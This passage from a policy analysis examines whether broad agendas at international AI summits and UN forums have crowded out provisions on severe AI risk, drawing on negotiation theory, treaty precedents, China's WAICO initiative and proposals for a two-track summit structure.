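A body can also continue its work while governments pay less attention to it. In his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Yet nothing from the report appeared in the declaration that governments endorsed later that month in New Delhi, with India as host.

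The link to national decisions has lasted better. Officials in London and Washington can examine models before release, and the EU's AI Office can compare a developer's conduct with the framework that developer supplied. These governments act on their own authority, so they need no consensus. But they may keep much of what they learn to themselves. If the American centre did stop publishing its findings, US officials would still know which models had failed its tests, while a government without its own institute would have to rely on the developer's account.

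## Do broad agendas crowd out severe-risk provisions?

The scientific report, the institutes and the companies' promises continued outside the summit negotiations. Warnings about severe risk disappeared from the declarations as the agendas grew, as we would expect if broad agendas crowd them out. But several other things changed at the same time, and some texts kept their warnings even as they took on more subjects.

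### How a clause can lose support when nobody changes their mind

A delegation can hold out on only a few points before the others lose patience, so it saves its effort for the subjects it cares about most. Suppose 21 governments are negotiating and each is prepared to fight over two subjects. Twenty of them want a clause on severe risk, but only four rank it in their top two. The remaining government wants the clause deleted. It faces 20 determined opponents if severe risk is the only subject, but only four if there are seven subjects, because the other 16 spend their effort on jobs, energy or computing power.

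A broad agenda can make a severe-risk clause much easier to remove, even when no government has changed its view of the danger. But under Underdal's law, agreements that need consensus go only as far as the least enthusiastic party accepts, so a government that opposes the clause would decide the outcome whether the agenda is broad or narrow. Crowding out therefore matters only if enough pressure could change that government's position.

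Severe risk also has fewer defenders than most subjects. The Group of 77 and China support capacity-building, and unions support clauses on jobs. The main advocates of severe-risk clauses are scientists and campaigners, who do not negotiate. The public does not put much pressure on ministers to keep these clauses either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

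The best evidence for this argument comes from the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, recalls a report in The Times that the US had set three conditions for the statement: no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. Torchio lists the same three objections. The final statement kept the environment and the UN but left out existential risk. If the reports are right, the US got its way only on existential risk, which had the fewest defenders of the three subjects.

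The timing makes this less certain. The safety paragraph was nearly final three days before the summit, and no public draft contains a warning that somebody later deleted. The hosts may have left a warning out before Washington asked them to.

### The critics of Paris and New Delhi

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the clearest prediction. He warned after the Paris summit that it would be a mistake for the Indian summit to combine extreme risks with faster AI development, inclusion and harms to society. He expected confusion, tension between groups with different priorities and, at best, "watered down outputs" on every subject. The New Delhi declaration a year later largely matched his prediction.

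His account of what went wrong in Paris is less about breadth. He says the host renamed the summit, announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and moved discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room. Companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme had no place for companies to report on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. An hour for that would have fitted easily into a summit with five tracks, so the omission looks like a choice. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also blames a choice, accusing the French and American governments of openly disdaining the idea of catastrophic risk.

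In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) come closer to arguing that broad agendas crowd out severe-risk provisions. They do not want wider public engagement to come "at the expense of" sustained work on frontier AI, and they criticise the series for letting each host set the agenda.

Other commentators were glad of the change in emphasis. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, called the Paris declaration a welcome shift away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), described India's emphasis on health, farming and education as a "useful corrective". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, said in Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) that she liked a summit where people could credibly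 talk about happiness and welfare.

Yet people who cared about present harms were also disappointed. Komaitis found no specific commitments in the New Delhi text on bias, misuse of surveillance or lost jobs. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions of job losses, power infrastructure and the effect on artists. Ó hÉigeartaigh had noticed the same lack of discussion of current harms in Paris. If other dangers had crowded out severe risk, the later declarations should have strong provisions on those dangers, but they have very few. The subjects that gained most were investment, access and adoption.

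### The texts side by side

The table lists the texts on civilian AI by date. The number of subjects comes from each text's own headings, priorities or themes, where it has them. This is a rough measure, since the Bletchley Declaration also mentions housing, biodiversity and food security in passing. The table leaves out summaries that no government had to accept, and the G7 leaders' later statements, which changed only in emphasis.

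| Text | Host or lead | Participants | Subjects | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | UNESCO | 193 states | 11 | 0 |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct, October 2023 | Japan | 7 states and the EU | 11 | 3 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UK | 28 countries and the EU | 1 | 3 |
| Safety testing statement, November 2023 | UK | 10 countries, the EU and companies | 1 | 3 |
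| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | US | 193 states | Several | 0 or 1 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 10 countries and the EU | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 10 countries and the EU | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 16 companies | 1 | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 27 countries and the EU | 3 | 3 |
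| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | 193 states | 1 | 0 |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | 193 states | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 governments | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| OECD reporting framework, February 2025 | OECD, for the G7 | 7 states and the EU | 7 | 4 |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | 193 states | 7 | 0 |
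| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | 90 countries and 2 organisations | 7 | 0 |

Three of the five single-subject texts reach level 3 or higher, compared with three of the ten broader ones. This difference is in the direction the crowding-out claim predicts, but the result is nearly circular, because the three single-subject texts that reach level 3 were about frontier safety and could hardly have left out severe risk. The other two were about safety science in general and capacity-building.

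The number of participants separates the texts better than the breadth of their agendas does. Six of the eight texts with fewer than 30 participants are at level 3 or 4. All seven with about 60 or more are at level 0, or at level 1 on a generous reading, including China's resolution, which covers only capacity-building. This fits Underdal's law, but larger groups also include more governments with other priorities, which could also explain the pattern. Five of the seven are also UN or UNESCO texts that never had a strong provision to lose, so the comparison is better evidence of where strong wording appears than of why it gets removed.

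Of the individual cases, Paris best fits the claim that broad agendas crowd out severe-risk provisions, and the Seoul leaders' declaration also fits it. The clearest exceptions are the Seoul ministerial statement and the OECD's 2026 questionnaire, which both added subjects and became more specific about severe risk.

The G7 leaders are a different kind of exception. They moved from managing AI's risks to promoting its use and protecting children, even though their group stayed small. Their agenda was broad from the start, so its breadth can't explain the change of emphasis.

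The General Assembly has the broadest agenda, and the panel it created warned of "catastrophic outcomes". This warning is weak evidence that broad agendas don't crowd out severe-risk provisions in negotiated texts, because the panel's members did not have to give up a paragraph on AI agents to get one on schools.

The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), a register of 103 documents, describes the overall change as a relocation in which safety language moved down into technical work on evaluation and up into the UN system. Political leaders, in this account, turned to computing power, data and capacity. The move into technical work fits the history of the safety institutes. Within the UN, safety language has been taken up by scientists, but hardly by member governments.

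### What else changed

The most obvious rival explanation is the change of administration in Washington. If it were right, severe-risk provisions would have weakened suddenly after January 2025 in any forum that needs American agreement, and less where other governments can outvote the US. The Paris statement, the G7 leaders' statements of 2025 and the new name of the American safety institute all fit this pattern. But the Seoul leaders' declaration and the first General Assembly resolution were already weak under the previous administration. The US also refused to sign in Paris, so the governments that did sign could have restored a warning without losing its signature. They may have seen little point. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that other countries have little leverage to force a global conversation because frontier development is so concentrated in the US and,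 to a lesser extent, China.

If the host's interests decide the wording, each summit's text should reflect what its host wants to promote. The UK wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment and India wanted access to technology. Perrigo writes that the Paris and New Delhi summits were as much trade fairs as diplomatic meetings. The explanation fits all four summits, partly because observers infer a host's interests from the summit it organised. New Delhi is a better test, and India's preferences were probably not the only reason the word "safety" disappeared there.

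Economic competition would produce a more gradual change. Governments competing to attract AI companies would avoid any wording that might slow those companies down, whether it concerned biological weapons or unfair hiring software. That would explain why present harms also received so little attention. CEPA's Anda Bologa describes Paris as a contest over who could fund computing power, and expects future agendas to follow the countries that can offer computing, training and finance. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a 2025 study of the rhetoric of AI leaders, dates the start of the shift to Seoul, where the hosts added innovation to the agenda, and attributes it to a combination of technological, commercial and political forces. But competition did not stop the EU or California from passing binding laws on frontier models, so it can't be decisive everywhere.

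Views of how near the danger is may also have changed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state that weighs the gains from building superintelligence against the harm from losing control of it, and finds that a moratorium is in the state's own interest once that harm is great enough. It treats the summits and safety institutes of 2023 to 2025 as a sign that governments were taking the harm seriously. But the declarations weakened as the technology advanced and company leaders shortened their forecasts, when they should have grown stronger if concern about losing control were the main influence. In New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Governments may not have believed such forecasts. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the opening address in Paris dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

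The summits provide too little evidence to separate these explanations. There have been only three transitions between summits, and between Seoul and Paris the host, the guest list, the agenda and the US administration all changed within nine months. The explanations also overlap, because a host that wants investment has reason both to choose a broad agenda and to avoid annoying Washington. The broad agenda would then be one way the host's interests shape the text.

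France provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It hosted the Paris summit in February 2025 and chaired the G7 digital ministers' meeting in October 2026. The same administration was in office in Washington both times, and there was no sign that competition had eased. The Paris statement named no severe risk, whereas the French chair's statement in October named several after a separate session on AI security. This contrast favours the crowding-out claim, but the October group was also much smaller, and its members did not have to adopt the statement jointly. In the 20 months between the meetings, frontier models also found serious flaws in widely used software, which made the danger harder to dismiss.

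### What studies of AI texts have measured

Researchers have begun using software to measure which subjects AI policy documents cover. But none of the studies below compares successive drafts of a text, where crowding out would be easiest to see.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) comes closest to covering the forums at issue here. It analyses 13 documents from 2018 to 2025 by the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A program grouped sentences with related vocabulary into topics, and a legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand. In the five documents from outside the EU, the most common topics included data governance, computing infrastructure, human rights, sustainable development and inclusion, none of which is a severe risk. This matches the weak wording of the UN and UNESCO texts, but the study omits the summit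 declarations and the G7 texts, so it can't show whether attention to severe risk declined there.

The same study did find one subject replacing another in the EU's documents, where ethical principles gave way to compliance and risk management around the time of the AI Act. The environment also received less attention there than elsewhere. A subject can therefore receive less attention when a text becomes more technical and legal, as well as when its agenda grows.

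A larger project used a language model to classify more than 950 laws, standards and policies by the risks they cover. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the best-covered risks were failures of governance, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. Risks from interactions between AI systems were among the least covered. Most of the documents are American, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* presents the results as indicative until further checks are done.

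*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) measured how thoroughly federal documents cover each risk, as well as whether they mention it. Most documents that mention a risk give it no more than a few sentences. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well. Brief treatment is thus normal for almost any risk in an AI policy document, even when one government writes alone. A short paragraph on severe risk is therefore poor evidence of crowding out unless an earlier version said more.

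A further difficulty is that "safety" has different associations in different places. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) mapped which words appear together in AI governance texts from the US, the EU and China. "Safety" appeared alongside robustness and reliability in American texts, health and security in European ones, and stability and testing in Chinese ones. The Chinese term, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, so replacing "safe" with "secure" may have mattered much less to the Chinese government than to the British one.

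### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Many critics of the Bletchley summit feared the opposite, that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

The researchers ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with another 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to one of four groups, which read about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, its benefits, or, in the control group, nothing. The existential-threat group read five headlines with short introductions. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines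 in the style of the New York Times so that they all read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result pointed towards distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. Participants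 generally thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results are fairly good evidence against the critics' fear about public opinion, at least for the minutes after someone reads a few headlines. We can infer much less from them about diplomats. A participant can rate every danger highly without giving anything up, but a delegation that fights for one clause has less time and goodwill for the next. Diplomats also follow their governments' instructions, whatever they personally find worrying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

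The experiments also test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from bias, which is the reverse of the crowding-out claim. Even if it never does, a long agenda could still leave negotiators too little time to discuss catastrophic risk.

A third possibility is that attention to one severe risk crowds out attention to others. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argues that talk of existential risk had distracted people from more urgent dangers of advanced models, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It praises the British and American institutes for testing for such dangers, and suggests that the word "safety" made them look preoccupied with human extinction. If governments shared that impression, some may have dropped the word while still caring about those dangers, which would help explain why the institutes' tests continued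 afterward.

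## Do broad agendas build coalitions that make such provisions last?

A long agenda takes up negotiators' time, but it also gives them more to trade, which is why broad agendas are said to build coalitions. Scholars have studied such trades since the 1970s, and some treaties that rely on them have lasted for decades.

### How two rejected proposals can pass together

Tollison and Willett (1979) wrote in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most well-known attempts to link separate issues were exercises of power, in which a country that dominated one area used its strength there to get its way in another. They added that linkage can also benefit both sides, because countries value things differently and can exchange concessions on separate issues much as traders exchange goods.

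Suppose one group of states exports advanced AI, another group imports it, and every decision needs the consent of both. The exporters propose a severe-risk clause requiring every state to keep untested frontier models off its market. The clause is worth +3 to the exporters and −1 to the importers, who would get new models later. The importers propose a capacity-building fund, which is worth +3 to them and −1 to the exporters, who would pay for it. Each proposal would fail by itself, but adopting both would leave each group better off by 2.

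Suppose the importers also ask for a limit on export controls for AI chips, worth +1 to them and −3 to the exporters.

| Proposal | Exporters | Importers | Passes by consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk clause alone | +3 | −1 | No |
| Capacity-building fund alone | −1 | +3 | No |
| Clause and fund | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Clause, fund and limit on export controls | −1 | +3 | No |

The exporters reject the three-part package because it is worse for them than no agreement, and the severe-risk clause fails with it. The importers could drop their extra demand, which hurts the exporters more than it helps the importers. But the importers might hold out, hoping the exporters will give in, and lose the fund as a result.

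*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) describes how adding an issue can create or destroy a "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Whether a severe-risk clause survives therefore depends on who wants each added subject and what the others would lose from it, not just on how many subjects there are. Bargaining over several issues also takes more work, a point that Tollison, Willett and Sebenius all emphasised, according to *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004).

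In the example, the group that receives the fund is also the one that objects to the clause. This was often not the case in the AI forums. Before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building as their top priority, but the most prominent opponent of severe-risk language since early 2025 has been the US, which doesn't need help with computing power. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which described severe risks in detail, although no fund came with it. To gain US support, a package would have to include something else, such as wider markets for American AI.

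### Why voluntary promises make weak bargains

In the example, both groups gain only if both keep their promises. If the importers keep untested models off their markets but the exporters never pay into the fund, the exporters gain 3 and the importers lose 1. If the exporters pay but the importers let the models in, the importers gain 3 and the exporters lose 1. Whatever the other group does, each group does better by 1 if it breaks its own promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they expect both groups to break their promises and gain nothing if there is only a single round and no enforcement.

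Neither group can deliver the other's half of the bargain, so its main protection is to withhold its own. That can work if the exchange repeats. For example, the exporters could pay in yearly instalments and stop if the importers let in untested models. But a summit declaration has no payment schedule and nobody to judge whether the other side has complied, and the next host can change the agenda. Checking whether money has arrived is also easier than checking whether a company tested its model properly, because much of the evidence about testing stays inside the company.

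Governments don't own much of what they would be trading, either. Most advanced models and chips belong to companies, so a government that promises access to them may have to buy them or pass a law.

These problems largely disappear if the parties are trading only words. A government can accept a sentence about catastrophe in return for a sentence about training. Both sides get what they bargained for once the host publishes the text, so the trade gives nobody a reason to repeat either sentence the following year. Such a trade may explain why the Bletchley signatories wrote about both catastrophic harm and developing countries' needs.

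### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Governments can also support the same measure for different reasons, without trading anything. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) recommended this approach for AI policy, where some researchers worried mainly about present harms and others about long-term dangers. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In one of Sunstein's examples, people agree to protect an endangered species, some because they feel an obligation to nature and others because they hope the species will yield new medicines. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps could likewise cooperate on selected projects while keeping their own views of what matters most.

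Independent testing is a good candidate for such an agreement. One government might want to know whether a model helps people make pathogens, and another whether medical software works for its own population. Pakistan's delegate in Geneva wanted countries to be able to evaluate AI so they could decide whether to trust it. All three could support a rule that gives outside testers access to models without agreeing on whose concern matters most.

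The objection is that the agreement may only hide a dispute until the funders have to settle it. If a testing centre can afford one new laboratory, its funders must decide whether the laboratory will work on pathogens or medical software, and the losing side may have helped build a centre that ignores its concern. A defender of broad agendas could answer that the centre would by then have staff and access to models, and that changing its priorities is easier than founding it.

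The UN's scientific panel supports this defence, because its members used a very general mandate to warn of catastrophe. The New Delhi declaration supports the objection, because its endorsers could read "potential security aspects" in different ways only because none of them had to act on it. For severe risk, an agreement backed for different reasons is most useful when one action, such as giving testers access, serves all of those reasons. A general promise of trustworthy AI leaves each government free to work only on the problems it already cared about.

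### What held older bargains together

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known exchange of restraint for technology. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to acquire them. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article III connects the two by allowing suppliers to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to these states only under safeguards, which in practice means international inspections, so a country that refuses inspectors can lose its supplies. The parties, including the nuclear powers, promise in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament.

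The treaty entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. Nearly every state has joined, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Alliances with nuclear powers and pressure from Washington and Moscow also discouraged new weapons programmes, so the exchange alone doesn't explain the treaty's success. The help may even have backfired, since Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. AI capacity-building raises a similar worry, because the skills and computing power that help a country develop vaccines could also help someone design a pathogen.

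The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has a much narrower subject, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 5 gave developing countries with low consumption of these chemicals ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. In London in 1990, the parties decided to create a fund under a new Article 10 to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. They planned $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if more countries, chiefly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

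Article 4 also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so governments could lose trade by staying out as well as gain money by joining. The fund still operates, and in 2016 the parties extended the protocol to another group of chemicals. The protocol's negotiators had an easier problem than AI negotiators do, because a few companies made most of the original chemicals and could develop substitutes. But the fund's design probably helped too. It paid for replacing those chemicals rather than for industrial development in general, so donors could check what their money bought.

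The World Trade Organization's Doha Round is the strongest warning against large packages. Ministers opened it in November 2001 with about 20 subjects and treated nearly all of them as a "single undertaking", meaning that no part would be final until governments had agreed on the rest. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) uses the term "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements span several subjects. A tie-in did succeed in the previous round, which ended in 1994, when developing countries accepted rules on intellectual property in a package that also promised better market access for their textiles and farm goods.

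Governments missed the January 2005 deadline for the Doha Round. Talks broke down in July 2008, partly over how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from sudden surges in imports, and that dispute held up the other subjects. In 2013 ministers took customs procedures out of the package and agreed on them separately. The resulting Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, lets developing countries delay particular obligations until they receive the help they need to meet them.

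The links that lasted were therefore specific. Nuclear supplies depended on inspections, and the ozone fund paid for replacing particular chemicals. In the Doha Round, by contrast, a government could hold up customs rules because it was unhappy about farming. Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) similarly recommends AI cooperation in separate fields, such as cybersecurity and healthcare, without first requiring agreement on broad principles. That would prevent a dispute in one field from blocking the others, but governments would lose the chance to trade concessions between fields. These precedents are all binding treaties or talks aimed at one, so they are better evidence of what AI summits lack than of what the summits could achieve with a better package.

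### More members or deeper commitments

Research on "breadth" in international agreements usually concerns the number of members, not the number of subjects. Researchers ask whether larger groups must settle for less depth, meaning a smaller change from what governments would have done anyway. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used a mathematical model to show that states keen on cooperation often reach deeper commitments if they start alone and admit others gradually than if they include everybody from the beginning. This is because, when membership grows gradually, the most reluctant governments do not help to write the first rules.

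Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced this trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If an agreement allows different levels of commitment, a reluctant state can join at a low level without weakening other states' commitments. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

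The G7's Hiroshima Code resembles the gradual approach, although the governments that later backed it took on almost no duties by doing so. At the AI summits, by contrast, the hosts wrote a new declaration each time the group changed.

Different levels of commitment are less reassuring for severe risk than for trade. If a country with a frontier developer chooses the lowest level, a model it fails to test could harm people everywhere. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, leaves a similar gap. It covers public bodies and companies acting for them but does not explicitly cover private use of AI, which it leaves to individual states, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. This gap matters because most frontier models come from private companies.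 A study by the research project ENSURED describes the treaty as a mixture of binding commitments and "trade-offs made to achieve consensus".

### Help without safety duties

None of the main AI texts from the summits, the General Assembly, UNESCO or the G7, including China's resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, makes help conditional on a safety duty. The UN has since discussed how to pay for capacity-building, but *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that the Secretary-General's report on the subject concerns "innovative voluntary financing options". Contributions would be voluntary, so there would be no money owed that could be withheld from a country that ignored a safety promise.

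The nearest thing to such a condition was a US export rule. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tied large exports of advanced AI chips to many countries to security requirements, such as protecting model weights from theft. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The United States had set the requirements as conditions on American sales, and no other government had agreed to them or had a package deal to defend.

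### China's pairing of development and safety

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, is the most ambitious attempt so far to build a coalition around capacity-building. Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) observed in May 2026 that developing countries had not yet backed Beijing's plans for new institutions. Twenty-nine countries then signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

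Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. By 9 November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported. No major Western democracy was among the original signatories, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

The agreement covers both development and safety. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through it article by article. Three of the agreement's four purposes are to make AI available to all, keep conditions for its development open and fair, and narrow the gap between countries. The fourth is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. WAICO's functions, all for civilian AI, include capacity-building, matching supply with demand among members,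 and aligning rules and technical standards. None of the provisions he describes names a severe risk, so the agreement is at level 0 on the strength scale.

The agreement doesn't make help depend on safety either. Membership is open to every state, and Magliveras found no criteria for admission, although WAICO's Council must approve each application. The Council could adopt safety rules later, and no single member could block them, because the Council may decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend the vote, and 18 votes could be enough to pass a rule. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China was the first to do so.

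In his speech at the World AI Conference the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced the largest offer of help. China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, develop cooperation centres with six groups of countries, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. In the same speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for early warning, emergency response and measures to "forestall loss of control". But he did not ask the recipients to do any of this in return for the training.

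The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, as published by Jiemian (2026), is more specific about severe risk. Its 15 points cover subjects including energy, trade and cultural diversity, but four deal with human control, frontier models, AI agents, and misuse by terrorists and criminals. The chair described possible threats to electricity, finance, telecommunications and transport, and said that leading companies should proceed "with prudence". These passages would be at level 2 if governments had adopted them, so a very broad agenda did not keep severe risk out of the statement. However, the paragraph on capacity-building sets no safety conditions, and no participant had to accept the chair's wording.

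The Chinese emphasis on "human control" may be leading to an incompletely theorized agreement. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China the term effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. WAICO members could therefore agree on a system for monitoring AI, then discover when deciding what to monitor that some want to stop models from escaping their operators and others want to stop models from criticising the government.

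China may also have its own reasons to support the safety language. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders pay more attention to safety now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, because a credible global leader has to engage with other countries' concerns. If she is right, the safety language does not depend on a bargain with developing countries and could last as long as China wants to be a global leader.

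Part of WAICO's appeal comes from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Chatham House gives the example of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released just before the conference. Such models are useful to poorer countries but give China little leverage over safety. Unlike a supplier of nuclear fuel, which can stop deliveries, China can't take back a model that has already been downloaded. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed limiting foreign downloads, which would let China attach conditions to future models but would also make the offer less attractive.

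Countries can also look for help elsewhere. The US leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. A country with two suppliers has less reason to accept safety duties from either. This was less of a problem with nuclear technology, because the US and the Soviet Union largely drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and the main exporters later agreed on common lists of goods that require safeguards. China and the US have no comparable arrangement for AI.

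## How could a forum stay broad and still act on severe risk?

Governments can act on severe risk without giving up broad forums. They could divide a summit into two tracks, agree on one narrow rule that every country can accept, or leave the hardest questions to direct talks between the US and China.

### A summit in two tracks

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed a lasting structure for the AI summits. Their 30 authors included researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutions. They considered three options for the scope of the series:

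- **Advanced AI alone**, as at Bletchley. Governments could concentrate on its risks, but might find the subject too negative.
- **Advanced AI and its opportunities**, as in Seoul. Benefits such as scientific discovery could attract more participants without losing the focus on the most capable systems.
- **Advanced AI and other subjects**, as in Paris, where the agenda included culture and the future of work. The authors feared that this would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into disputes such as how to regulate social media.

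They recommended splitting the summit so that it could cover both risks and benefits:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | Public benefits and wider social effects of advanced AI |
| Governments | A core group, possibly 15 countries and the EU | A broader set, invited by the host or proposed by the core group |
| Who sets the agenda | A committee of Track 1 members, using a plan for several years | The host |
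| Main product | Any political declaration | Other initiatives |

The suggested core group includes the US, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Members would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities or their legal authority over leading developers. The main AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

Core members would choose each host two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. A small permanent staff would work alongside each host's team and could track promises. Ministers and technical officials would meet between summits to check progress. At such a meeting in late 2024, for example, they could have asked who was writing the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

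A separate track on advanced AI directly addresses the problem of other topics crowding out severe risk, because its delegates don't have to choose between severe risk and jobs. The G7's digital ministers held a similar separate session on AI security in October 2026.

Even with a separate track, either the US or China could veto a strong clause, since both would belong to Track 1. A small group can also write a weak text, as the Seoul leaders' declaration shows. Velasco and colleagues would leave hosts with "final authority" over what their summits produce, so a host could still publish a declaration on other subjects. Separation could also make bargains harder. For example, governments would find it harder to link safety tests to access to computing power if they discussed them in different tracks.

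### What governments had adopted by July 2026

In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series had grown and had hosts lined up until 2028, but still relied on "informal governance structures, host-driven agendas, and an ad hoc secretariat". They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits.

The hosts have come closest to following the advice on planning ahead. In New Delhi in February 2026, Swiss President Guy Parmelin offered Geneva as the 2027 venue and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host (Swissinfo, 2026). Switzerland had already prepared its offer in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three successive hosts are therefore in contact, but each still sets its own agenda.

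### Who would be left out

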